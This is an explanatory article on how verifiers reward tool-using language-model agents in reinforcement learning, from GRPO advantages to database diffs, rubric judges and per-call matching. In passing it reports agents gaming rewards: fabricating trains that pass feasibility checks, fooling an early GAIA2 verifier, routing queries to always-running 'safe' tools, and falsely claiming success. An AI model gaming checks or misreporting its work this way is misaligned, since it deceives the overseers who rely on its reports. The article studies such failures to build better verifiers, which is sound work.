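# Trajectory-Level and Turn-Level Verifiers as Rewards for Tool-Using Language Model Agents

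## How tool-using agents are trained with verifier rewards

In current AI research, an agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a search engine, a database or a code interpreter, and reading what they return. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a verifier (a program or another model) accepts, rejects or scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes well-scored behaviour more likely. A trajectory-level verifier evaluates the attempt as a whole, while a turn-level verifier evaluates each step separately. Some systems use both, and the choice affects what the agent learns and the resources needed for checking.

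### A trip from Suzhou to Wuhan

For example, *DeepTravel* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) describes a travel-planning agent that the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi has offered in its business travel app since June 2025. One user wanted to go from Suzhou to the Wuhan Conference Center on June 26, arrive before 3 p.m., and stay near the river.

The agent first reasoned in writing about what the user needed and settled on direct high-speed trains leaving before noon, with an hour set aside for crossing the city. It then issued a *tool call*, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. This call used `train_search` to find trains from Suzhou to Wuhan on 2025-06-26. The tool returned a list of trains as text, which is called the *tool response* (or, in many papers, an observation). A second call, to `hotel_search` for Wuhan with check-in on June 26 and check-out on June 27,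 returned several hotels near the river. In its answer, the agent recommended two trains, the G3124 at 06:54 to Wuhan Station and the D3056 at 08:06 to Hankou Station, and two hotels, one of them 233 metres from the riverfront.

One cycle of reasoning, tool call and tool response is a *turn*. The whole run, from the request to the final answer, is a *trajectory*. This trajectory has two turns followed by an answer, though some papers count the answer as one more turn. *PACT* (2026), a paper on training tool-use agents, writes a trajectory with $T$ turns as

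$$\tau = (u_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, u_T, a_T, o_T, y)$$

where $u$ is a piece of reasoning, $a$ a tool call, $o$ a tool response and $y$ the final answer. A run ends when the agent answers or reaches a limit on turns, which Ning and colleagues set at eight. Agents in other fields go on much longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how training methods divide credit among an agent's actions, puts typical runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. One software-engineering set-up in the survey averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

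### Reinforcement learning and the GRPO advantage

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, while supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative, trains it to copy finished examples. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists what reinforcement learning needs instead of those examples: an environment to act in, a set of tasks and a reward. The agent attempts the tasks, and the algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in attempts that scored well and lowers it for those in attempts that scored badly. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts agent training with older preference-based training of chatbots, where an episode is one prompt and one response. An agent's episode has many steps, and each tool response changes what the agent sees next, so a single reward at the end has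 to cover a whole series of decisions.

A trajectory includes tool responses, such as the list of trains from the database, as well as the agent's own text. It would make no sense to reward the agent for text it didn't write, so trainers *mask* the tool responses. The agent still reads them, but the update applies only to tokens it generated.

A reward also needs something to compare it with. An accepted itinerary is unremarkable if the agent nearly always succeeds at that request, and valuable if it nearly always fails. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older and still common algorithm, handles this by training a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at the same task and compares them with one another. For attempt $i$ with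 reward $r_i$, the *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose the agent tries the Wuhan request eight times, the group size Ning and colleagues use. The verifier gives two itineraries a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

- The mean is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$.
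- Each success gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The eight advantages sum to zero, so the positive advantages of the two successes balance the negative advantages of the six failures. Each attempt's advantage is larger in magnitude when its outcome is rarer. With one success in eight, that success gets about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. With four successes, each success gets +1 and each failure −1.

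If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so the advantages are all zero and the agent learns nothing from the request. Eight near misses have the same effect as eight hopeless itineraries if the verifier gives all of them a 0. The agent also learns nothing if all eight attempts succeed. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this occurs. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, a group of $G$ attempts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight attempts, about 10% of groups are unanimous for a task the agent solves a quarter of the time, and 66% for a task it solves one time in twenty. Across the 215,608 mathematics problems of the Big-Math dataset, they put the share of unanimous groups at 44%. They also prove that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a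 group's rewards is the multiplier on the group's combined update, so a group has the most influence when half its attempts succeed.

Silent groups, in which every attempt gets the same reward, waste computation because generating eight trajectories with real tool calls takes so much of it. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling tasks and discards the unanimous ones until the batch is full. Ning and colleagues discard any group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 or less. With eight attempts and rewards of 0 or 1, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.33, so their rule removes exactly the unanimous groups. They also store the requests on which every attempt failed and retry them later, when the agent has improved and may succeed.

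Standard GRPO gives all the agent's tokens in a trajectory the same advantage. If one of the six failed attempts searched for trains perfectly and then invented a hotel, both steps get an advantage of −0.58. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO separates successful trajectories from failed ones but does not distinguish between the decisions inside a trajectory. These errors in credit partly average out over enough groups, because good train searches should appear more often in successful trajectories. They average out more slowly as runs get longer, which is why some variants compute a separate advantage for each turn.

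### Verifiers and their errors

The reward is the verifier's output, and verifiers differ a lot in how they produce it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier noise, groups them by what they compare a response with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and tests whether it is equivalent to a reference answer. An execution-based checker runs the response, for instance by running a program against unit tests. Other rewards use neither method, and the important one for agents is the *model judge*, a language model that scores the work against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Ning and colleagues use the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as a model judge, with rubrics that people wrote.

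A verifier can make a *false accept* (false positive) by passing bad work, such as an itinerary whose train arrives at 3:40 p.m., or a *false reject* (false negative) by failing good work, perhaps because the judge misread a timetable. Over many trajectories, a verifier's *precision* is the share of accepted trajectories that are good, and its *recall* is the share of good trajectories that it accepts.

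A verifier's precision is easy to misread because it also depends on the agent. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of good trajectories and 10% of bad ones. If an agent produces 1,000 trajectories and 200 are good, the verifier accepts 180 good ones and 80 bad ones, so its precision is 69%. If a weaker agent produces only 50 good trajectories out of 1,000, the verifier accepts 45 good ones and 95 bad ones, and its precision drops to 32%, although its recall is still 90%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives this caution about its own comparison of two model judges. Each judge graded the agent it had helped to train, so the gap in precision could come partly from the agents.

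Both kinds of error also depend on what counts as "good". If the standard is a correct final answer, the verifier is right to accept a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* notes that the same verdict is a false accept if the standard includes valid reasoning.

A mathematics problem can have a single reference answer, such as 14, but the Wuhan request has none. Either train might be acceptable, and so might a later one. Several hotels are near the river, and "near" has no agreed limit in metres. The best choice depends on the traveller's budget and taste, and the right choice on Monday can be sold out by Tuesday. Comparing the agent's itinerary with one stored itinerary would therefore reject many acceptable itineraries.

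A verifier for an open-ended task therefore tests properties that any good answer should have. It can check some of these directly, by comparing the itinerary with the 3 p.m. deadline and with the trains listed in the tool responses. Others, such as whether a day's schedule is reasonable, need judgment. Intermediate steps are even harder to grade. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that a line of mathematics is usually right or wrong, whereas the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut, and researchers have had to estimate it from the run's eventual outcome. For example, searching for trains before hotels was probably not a mistake, but a verifier can't confirm this from that turn alone.

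### History: outcome and process supervision in mathematics

Research on math problems introduced the distinction between judging results and judging steps into language-model training. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared outcome supervision, which uses only the final answer, with process supervision, which covers each reasoning step. On grade-school problems, the two gave similar final-answer error rates (23.5% and 22.3% without a learned reward model). They differed more in the quality of the reasoning. Among solutions with correct answers, at least 12.4% contained a wrong step when training rewarded the answer directly, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and 800,000 human labels on individual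 steps. Its process-supervised model selected a correct solution from many samples for 78.2% of test problems, more than its outcome-supervised counterpart. The researchers did not use this model as a reward for reinforcement learning. Because human step labels are expensive, later researchers replaced them, first by sampling continuations from each step to see how often they reach the right answer, and more recently, as in *LeanPRM* (2026), by using the proof-checking language Lean.

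### Three choices behind "trajectory-level" and "turn-level"

Lightman and colleagues' model scored every step, and then they multiplied the step scores into one number per solution. Whether that counts as step-level supervision depends on which part of the process one has in mind. The labels "trajectory-level" and "turn-level" run into the same trouble, because they blur three choices that a designer can make separately:

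- what evidence the check reads,
- what question it asks about that evidence,
- which tokens receive the resulting reward.

The evidence might be only the request and the final itinerary, or it might include every tool call and response along the way. The same evidence can be used to check different things. For the hotel turn of the Wuhan trip, a check could test whether the call ran without an error, whether it was a sensible search to make, or whether the final itinerary agrees with what the search returned. If the agent had searched for a room from June 27 instead of June 26 and then copied the results faithfully, the first and third checks would pass, even though the traveller would have no room for the first night.

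Ning and colleagues' turn-level verifier compares the itinerary with the tool response from every turn, but the system returns a single 0 or 1 for the whole run, and GRPO applies it to all the agent's tokens. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), which describes a way of building test tasks for agents, also uses an all-or-nothing reward for its rubrics. The reward is the product of the verdicts on $K$ named criteria, $R = \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k$, where each $v_k$ is either 0 or 1. An itinerary that meets the deadline and is near the river but names a hotel that doesn't exist scores 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. The developer can look up which criterion failed, but GRPO can't use that information if it trains on the product alone.

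A check on the end result can also be used to assign credit to particular turns. *VICT* (2026) starts with a verifier that checks a finished flight-booking run for a completed booking, a price within budget and a correct route. Its method traces each condition back to the actions that satisfied it and gives extra credit only to those actions.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) name the main ways to assign rewards in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*. A *terminal* reward scores only the outcome. A *delayed* reward adds scores for individual turns but combines all the scores into one number for the trajectory. A *per-turn* reward assigns each score to the turn that earned it. Delayed and per-turn rewards can use the same checks and add up to the same total, so comparing them isolates the effect of where the reward is assigned. Terminal and per-turn rewards differ in both what is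 checked and where the reward is assigned, so a gain from one over the other could come from either difference.

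## Checks on the whole trajectory

The main designs for trajectory-level verifiers differ in what they compare the run with. The simplest design checks the finished result against the constraints in the request. If the task changes something in an application, a verifier can compare the application's data before and after the run, or match the agent's actions against a list a person wrote in advance. When neither is possible, developers use a model judge, which reads a recording of the run or inspects the software directly.

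### Constraints on the finished result

Ning and colleagues start with a feasibility check. A model judge receives the trajectory and checks whether the final itinerary puts events in a logical order, is geographically plausible and meets the user's stated requirements, such as seeing a particular sight within a given time. It returns a pass or a fail.

For the Wuhan trip, the check comes down to a few comparisons:

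- The journey starts in Suzhou on June 26 and ends at the Wuhan Conference Center.
- The train's arrival time plus the time to cross the city comes to before 3 p.m.
- The hotel is near the river, and check-in is on the day of arrival.

In the second comparison, the train has to arrive before 2 p.m. because the agent allowed an hour for crossing the city. A train that arrives at 2:20 fails, even though it reaches Wuhan before the deadline. But the hour was the agent's own estimate. It didn't call its route-planning tool, which returns travel times, and its two recommended trains stop at different stations, so the crossing times may differ. A verifier that uses this estimate without checking it can pass an itinerary that gets the traveller there late.

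An itinerary can also be feasible but contain invented facts. If the agent invents a train that leaves at 07:30 and arrives at 12:40, the train satisfies every comparison. Invented trains may well do so more often than real ones, because the agent can choose times that fit. Annotators judged 87.6% of the deployed agent's itineraries feasible and 84.4% free of invented facts, so fabrication was at least as common a fault as an unworkable schedule. Ning and colleagues leave fabrication to turn-level checks, which run only on itineraries that pass the feasibility check. An agent that remembers a train number and happens to be right also gets the same feasibility verdict as one that looked it up.

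### The state that a run leaves behind

Many tasks require an agent to change something, such as a calendar or a shopping order. The agent's closing message is weak evidence that it made the change, and a screenshot may not show it. *OpenComputer* (2026), a system for building desktop tasks with verifiers, queries the application's own data because many success conditions never appear on screen. Each verifier has a written test plan and tests that run against the live application.

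In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of evidence for Microsoft's browser agents. They built six sandboxed websites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace, whose databases they control and reset between runs. They snapshot the database before and after each run and compare the two versions row by row with `sqldiff`. A model judge then reads the differences and decides whether the run made the changes the task called for and no others.

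Suppose the task is to move a meeting with Ana from 2 p.m. to 3 p.m. A correct run changes the time in one row. If the agent creates a second meeting at 3 p.m. and leaves the first in place, the difference contains a new row and no changed row, so the judge should reject it. If the agent moves the meeting but also deletes next Thursday's lunch, the difference includes the deleted row, which a judge with only a screenshot of today's calendar would probably miss.

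Some tasks only ask for information, such as the date of a project review, and don't change the database. For these, Awadallah and colleagues compute a reference answer when they create the task and compare the agent's final answer with it, so an agent that guesses the right date passes.

Two snapshots also don't record what happened between them. An agent might delete the wrong meeting, notice, and recreate it exactly. Depending on how the application numbers its rows, the difference between the snapshots could be the same as after a run without the mistake. This may not matter much for a calendar, but if an agent temporarily makes a private file public, restoring the setting doesn't undo the exposure.

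Awadallah and colleagues cover some of this with two more model judges. One rates efficiency from 1 to 5, looking for loops and unnecessary actions, and rejects runs below 4. The other checks that the agent stops at *critical points* to ask the user before doing something irreversible or filling in personal details it doesn't have. A flight booking can leave the right row in the database and still fail this check because the agent paid without permission. A run has to pass all three verifiers. The team used them to select demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't show how well the verifiers would work as rewards, when an agent has many chances to find work that they wrongly accept.

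The bigger restriction is that comparing databases requires access to the site's database, which the owner of a live website won't usually provide. On live sites, the same team relies on a rubric judge, whose verdicts they describe as noisier. They prefer to recreate tasks in a sandbox when they can.

### Matching actions against a reference

A verifier can cover more of the history by checking each change as the agent makes it. *GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of 1,120 tasks on a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools. Its ARE verifier is named after Agents Research Environments, the platform the benchmark runs on.

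The platform labels every tool as *read*, such as searching an inbox, or *write*, such as sending an email. The verifier ignores read actions, since there are many reasonable ways to look for something and looking doesn't change anything. For each task, an annotator recorded the smallest set of write actions that completes it and noted any that must happen in a particular order.

One of the benchmark's tasks asks the agent to message the colleagues whom the user is meeting today, ask who is ordering the cab, and order one if nobody replies within three minutes. If there are two colleagues, the reference contains two messages and a cab order that depends on both. The verifier first counts how often the agent used each write tool, and fails the run if the counts differ from the reference. It then tries to pair each reference action with one of the agent's actions, using four tests:

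- *Consistency*: the two actions must use the same tool with equivalent arguments. Recipients and other identifiers have to match exactly, while a model judge decides whether the wording of a message is close enough.
- *Causality*: the agent must have sent both messages before ordering the cab, though it can send them in either order.
- *Timing*: if the reference specifies a delay, the agent may act up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. The cab order has to come between 175 and 205 seconds after the messages.
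- *Completeness*: every reference action needs a partner, or the run fails.

These tests can detect harmful steps that the agent later undoes. Froger and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it. The final calendar is right, but the extra write actions distinguish the run from one in which the agent placed the event correctly the first time.

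The same strictness causes false rejects, because the verifier accepts only one set of write actions. An agent that sends the text through the Messages app fails if the reference uses the Chats app, even if the colleague would read either. *ARE* (2025), the earlier paper on the platform, explains that the platform's designers avoid this problem by writing tasks with a single correct set of write actions. That works for a benchmark but excludes most open-ended requests. An annotator adapting the Wuhan trip would have to add requirements until only one train and one hotel met them.

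Ignoring read actions also lets correct guesses pass. In the benchmark's search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live, the only write action is the message with the answer, so an agent that guesses the right city passes even if it never opened the contacts list.

Froger and colleagues tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled trajectories. For comparison, they gave a model judge all the same criteria and the agent's actions in one prompt and asked for a verdict.

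| Verifier | Model used as judge | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE verifier | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| ARE verifier | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| ARE verifier | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

About a third of the trajectories were good, which follows from the three figures in each row. The judge alone must then have accepted about a third of the bad ones, and the ARE verifier, using the same Llama model, fewer than 1%. The verifier did better because it does the counting, ordering and exact matching in code and asks the model only narrow questions, such as whether two emails are equivalent. Switching to other models made much less difference, even though the developers had tuned the prompts for Llama. The tasks were designed to have a unique solution, so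 these numbers are probably a best case.

Before labelling any real runs, the developers tested the verifier on altered copies of the reference runs. Some alterations keep a run valid and others make it invalid, and the verifier has to classify each copy correctly. For instance, swapping the two messages to colleagues should leave the run valid, while changing a recipient should not. These tests need no labelling, and the developers can rerun them after every change to the code. But they only cover mistakes the developers thought of, and an agent in training did find an unanticipated way to fool an early version. The altered runs also may not resemble what an agent would do.

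### Rubric judges that read the whole run

On most websites, a checker has no database to compare and no single correct sequence of actions to match. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes three model judges that Microsoft used instead to check runs of its earlier browser agent. One read the text of the run and judged whether it fitted the request. Another wrote a rubric and scored the run against it. The third compared the agent's answer with the most relevant screenshots, mainly to catch invented details, such as a calorie count that appears nowhere in the recipe. Together the judges agreed with people on 83.3% of runs, with a false-accept rate of 16.7% and a false-reject rate of 18.4%.

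Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, rebuilt this into what they call the Universal Verifier. It takes the request, the actions and all the screenshots, and works roughly as follows:

1. It writes a rubric from the request alone.
2. It scores every screenshot for relevance to every criterion and keeps the most relevant few for each.
3. It scores the rubric twice, first from the action history and then with the screenshots, which take precedence over anything the agent claimed.
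4. It looks separately for side effects that the user didn't ask for, such as a warranty added to the basket.
5. It gives a process score between 0 and 1 and a separate yes or no on the outcome.

Many of these steps fix specific failures. When one prompt both wrote and scored the rubric, the judge invented criteria that suited what the agent had done. Rubrics also included requirements the user never stated and overlapping criteria, so the agent lost points several times for one early mistake. When a user asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic, the rubric needs a criterion that applies only when organic ones are unavailable. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's improvement during development to better rubrics.

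The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in A} \text{points available}_i}$$

where $A$ is the set of criteria that apply. It doesn't penalise the agent for things outside its control. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall can score 1.0 for process and still fail on outcome, because the user has no product. A reward based on outcome alone would punish that agent for the login wall, while a process reward would treat the failed purchase as a success.

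To measure agreement with people, Rosset and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who each answer "success" half the time would agree on half the runs by chance, so if they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. On 106 runs that outside annotators labelled, the Universal Verifier's kappa for outcomes was 0.58, while the annotators' agreement with one another was between 0.53 and 0.57. Two older judges, WebJudge and WebVoyager, scored 0.26 and 0.13.

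The false-accept rate on those runs was 8%, against 40% for WebJudge and 60% for WebVoyager. On another 140 runs, which Microsoft's own experts labelled, it was 1%. The 8% is the better estimate for new tasks, since the developers had used the 140 runs to guide their changes. The verifier also rejected 31% of the good runs in the outside set and 32% in the other. The older judges also accepted fewer bad runs and rejected more good ones when given the same underlying model, GPT-5.2. On the 140 runs, WebVoyager's false-accept rate fell from 45% to 10%, but its false-reject rate rose from 24% to 44%.

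Human labels are an imperfect standard here too. After reading the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly all from success to failure, because it had identified a mistake they'd missed. Some of the verifier's apparent false rejections may therefore have been correct. A confident written explanation may also have persuaded some annotators to change correct judgments.

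Awadallah and colleagues use the Universal Verifier for the live websites in *Fara-1.5*, and accept runs with a process score of at least 0.8. The verifier's near-zero false-accept rate applies only to its outcome verdict. Its false-accept rate for process was 20% on the outside set. A run that ends at a login wall can also become a training example, which makes sense if the aim is to teach good browsing, but the data will include runs where the user got nothing.

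All these judges depend on what the recording shows. A file the agent failed to save can look the same on screen as one it saved.

### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge that can use the computer after the agent has finished can check whether the file is there. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a judge, VAGEN, which starts with the evidence that is easiest to check. It first looks at the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If those aren't enough, it opens earlier screenshots, and only then runs shell commands or Python, or clicks through the application itself. The summary leaves out the agent's plans and reasoning, which in weaker agents contain many errors that could mislead the judge.

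VAGEN was compared with other judges on 361 desktop tasks from the benchmark OSWorld-Verified, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model for every judge. A judge given only the request and the final screenshot agreed with human labels of one agent's runs 73.8% of the time. A judge given the full action history and the last 15 screenshots agreed 84.7% of the time, and VAGEN agreed 92.9% of the time. GRPO training with VAGEN's verdicts as rewards raised a smaller agent's success rate from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with about 30.5% for the next-best judge.

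The experiment also exposed errors in the benchmark's hand-written test scripts, which check the end state of each task. VAGEN's precision on the same runs was 79.2% measured against the scripts' labels and 94.0% against human labels. The gap suggests that, of every 100 runs VAGEN accepted, the scripts had rejected roughly 15 that people considered successful, perhaps often because the agent had found a solution the script's writer hadn't expected.

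*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts more restrictions on what counts as evidence. Its judge first explores the environment, for example to find where a note-taking app stores its files, and then writes the rubric. Rosset and colleagues had kept the rubric separate from the run to avoid tailoring it to the agent's behaviour. *VeriCUA* guards against this by requiring every mandatory criterion to follow from the user's request. The judge can use what it learns by exploring to decide where to look, but not to add a condition for success.

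The agent's statement that it saved the note is only a claim and can never satisfy a criterion. The judge can mark a criterion as met after one reading of stored data, such as the file's contents, but can mark it as unmet only after two separate checks agree. If the evidence is insufficient, the judge abstains. It can only use tools from a fixed read-only list, and the system compares the relevant data before and after the inspection to make sure the judge hasn't changed it.

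Sun and colleagues compared it with a judge that reads the recording in a single pass and with checking scripts that a model writes for each task. Each cell gives the share of bad runs accepted, then the share of good runs accepted. Abstentions count as rejections.

| Verifier | AndroidWorld (phone) | OSWorld (desktop) | ScienceBoard (scientific software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass judge | 15.4% / 69.7% | 27.9% / 75.0% | 24.8% / 60.0% |
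| Generated script | 16.9% / 84.8% | 25.9% / 78.1% | 21.7% / 72.5% |
| VeriCUA | 7.7% / 87.9% | 13.9% / 71.3% | 5.4% / 60.0% |

VeriCUA had the fewest false accepts in each of the three environments, and it rejected about 80% of the runs in which the agent falsely reported success. The generated scripts did badly on scientific software partly because the model wrote them without looking at the application, so some queried the wrong location. But on OSWorld and ScienceBoard, the scripts accepted more of the successful runs than VeriCUA did. VeriCUA abstained on 18% of runs on AndroidWorld, 22% on OSWorld and 30% on ScienceBoard, and some of those runs had succeeded.

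The benchmarks' official scripts supplied the correct answers for this comparison, so errors like those Cui and colleagues found could affect the figures. In a separate analysis of recorded runs, Sun and colleagues gave suspected labelling errors to another model without identifying the source of each verdict. Its verdict matched VeriCUA's in 63% of cases.

Inspecting the environment helps most with results that a screenshot doesn't show. It can't reveal a step that the agent undid, unless the application keeps a log or someone took a snapshot at the right moment. It may not help with the invented train either. The itinerary is only text, and the timetable that could refute it is in a tool response from the middle of the run, or in a live database that may have changed since. A judge that inspects the computer afterwards could confirm that the agent saved the itinerary correctly and still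 miss that the train doesn't exist.

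## Checks on individual turns

Turn-level verifiers read the middle of the run, where a tool response can expose an invented train. They can test three things:

- whether a call was *valid*, so that the tool could run it,
- whether the call was *useful* for the task,
- whether the final answer *agrees* with what the tool returned.

As with the hotel search for the wrong night, one turn can pass some of these tests and fail others.

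### Valid calls: schemas and execution

A program can check a tool call's validity without a model judge. Every tool comes with a *schema*, a machine-readable description of its name, parameters and the type of value each parameter takes. For example, `train_search` takes a departure city, an arrival city and a date, so a program can detect a call with no date. It can also run the call and see whether the tool returns an error.

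Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TIER*, build a reward from these checks and a check of the answer:

- *Format* is worth 1 point if the program can parse the calls. If it can't, the whole reward is 0.
- *Schema* is worth up to 3 points: 1 if every tool name exists, 1 for parameters and 1 for data types. Each mismatch in parameters or types costs 0.25, and a single invented tool name costs all 3 points.
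- *Execution* is worth 1 point, but only if every call runs.
- *Answer* is worth 5 points if the final output matches the expected answer.

The total, at most 10, is then divided by 10 to give a score between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent makes two correct calls and a third that leaves out the date, so the tool returns an error and the agent has no answer. The agent gets 1 point for format, 2.75 for schema and nothing else, so its score is 0.375. If every call runs but the answer is wrong, the score is 0.5.

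This reward requires a reference answer but not a reference run. To test it, Kulkarni and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,710 queries that need between zero and six tool calls, using 163 simulated tools. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with different rewards and tested each version on tools it hadn't seen. The table gives accuracy by the number of calls a query needs.

| Reward | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls | 6 calls |
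|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer | 94.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Format, answer and execution | 87.3% | 12.6% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Format, answer and schema | 95.2% | 14.7% | 22.2% | 0% |
| All four | 99.4% | 97.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Similarity to a reference run (ToolRL) | 90.0% | 14.7% | 24.4% | 0% |

Adding the execution check without the schema check lowered one-call accuracy. In the training logs, the agent sent most queries to a few "safe" tools that always ran, whether or not they answered the question. Kulkarni and colleagues say the schema check prevents this by helping the agent tell tools apart. That can't be the full explanation, because a well-formed call to a safe tool satisfies the schema too. Perhaps the schema points matter because they give partial credit for a flawed attempt at the right tool, which would otherwise earn less than a safe call.

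The experiment is better evidence about what to check than about training over many turns, because the model wrote all its calls at once, with placeholders for results it hadn't yet seen, and the reward combined the checks into one score per attempt. The simulated tools also never time out, but an outage at a real booking service would cause the all-or-nothing execution rule to penalise the agent. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) averages validity over the calls instead, so one failed call in three reduces the credit by at most a third. Kulkarni and colleagues reject averaging because a failed call can leave every later call without its input.

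A call can also satisfy the schema with made-up values, such as an invented order number. In *CAST* (2026), a model judge tries to trace each argument to a user message or an earlier tool response, and flags any that it can't trace. The prompt tells the judge to flag an argument when in doubt, so false rejects are likely. A judge that followed the prompt literally would flag the June 27 check-out date in the Wuhan run, because the user gave only the date of travel and the agent worked out the check-out date.

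### Matching calls to a reference run

A reference run gives a verifier the right values as well as the right types. GAIA2's verifier uses one to pass or fail a whole run, whereas Qu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MatchTIR*, score each call by its similarity to a reference call:

$$S = n \cdot \frac{n + J + v}{2 + k}$$

$n$ is 1 if the two calls use the same tool and 0 otherwise. $J$ is the number of parameter names the calls share divided by the number of distinct names across both, and $v$ is how many of the $k$ reference parameters have the right value. Because $n$ multiplies everything, correct arguments sent to the wrong tool get no reward. *MATCH* (2026) calls rewarding such arguments credit leakage.

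For the Wuhan trip, suppose the reference run has a train search for June 26, a hotel search for June 26–27, and a route search from the station to the conference center. The agent searches for trains on June 27, notices the mistake and searches again for June 26, then searches for hotels for June 27–28. If each call has three parameters, the scores are:

| Agent's call | Reference: trains, June 26 | Reference: hotels, June 26–27 | Reference: route |
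|---|---|---|---|
| Trains, June 27 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trains, June 26 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hotels, June 27–28 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The train search for June 27 gets (1 + 1 + 2)/5 = 0.8 because two of its three values are right. The hotel search has only the city right, so it gets (1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.6.

If each call received its best score, the agent could collect reward by repeating the same search. Qu and colleagues therefore pair the agent's calls with the reference calls one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total score. Here, the algorithm pairs the second train search with the train reference and the hotel search with the hotel reference, for a total of 1.6. The first train search has no partner, so it gets 0, or a penalty if the developer sets one. Only calls that the agent made receive scores, so the missing route search doesn't lower any score, but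 it may lead to a worse answer.

A softer variant lets several calls share the credit for one reference call, so the mistaken train search would also earn some credit. Averaged over three benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 39.9 with one-to-one pairing, 38.5 with shared credit and 34.9 with a reward for the answer alone. Qu and colleagues suggest that shared credit scored lower because it rewards calls that are nearly right but fail in practice. One-to-one pairing also rewards such calls, though. In the example, it gives 0.6 to a hotel search that leaves the traveller without a room on the first night.

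It can also mark down a correct call. In an example from Kulkarni and colleagues, an agent looking for Japanese restaurants rated above 4.2 can filter by cuisine and rating in either order and get the same final list. If the reference filters by cuisine first and the agent filters by rating first, each of the agent's two filter calls has one right value (the cuisine or the rating) and one wrong value (the list it filters), so each scores (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75.

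The evidence on whether this becomes a bigger problem in longer runs is mixed. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment, the reward based on a reference run scored 0% on queries needing five or six calls. Qu and colleagues saw their largest improvement over the untrained 8-billion-parameter model on tasks needing 8 to 11 calls, from 34.9 to 49.2. But Kulkarni and colleagues gave each attempt a single score, and the two sets of tasks may differ in how many valid solutions they allow. Neither result applies to open-ended tasks, for which Qu and colleagues acknowledge that reference calls are hard to write.

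A judge trained on reference answers can score responses to new tasks that have no reference. Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model to Critique Them All*, had five models respond at the same point in a conversation and scored the responses against a reference. A response with the wrong number of calls, or with duplicate calls, got 0. When they trained a judge to predict these scores, it imitated their distribution without getting better at analysing the calls. They had more success training the judge to pick the better response in each of 30,000 pairs.

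### Whether a call was useful

A verifier without a reference run needs another definition of a useful call. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it with two labels, each 0 or 1. *Necessity* is 1 if the call makes real progress on the task, and *quality* is 1 if its arguments are good. The score is the product of the two labels, so it is 1 only when both are 1.

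Their examples of failed calls include:

- a search for Bill Dvorak's nationality, when the question was about his fifth cousin's (low quality),
- two near-identical searches on whether Puerto Rico and the United States are the same country (unnecessary),
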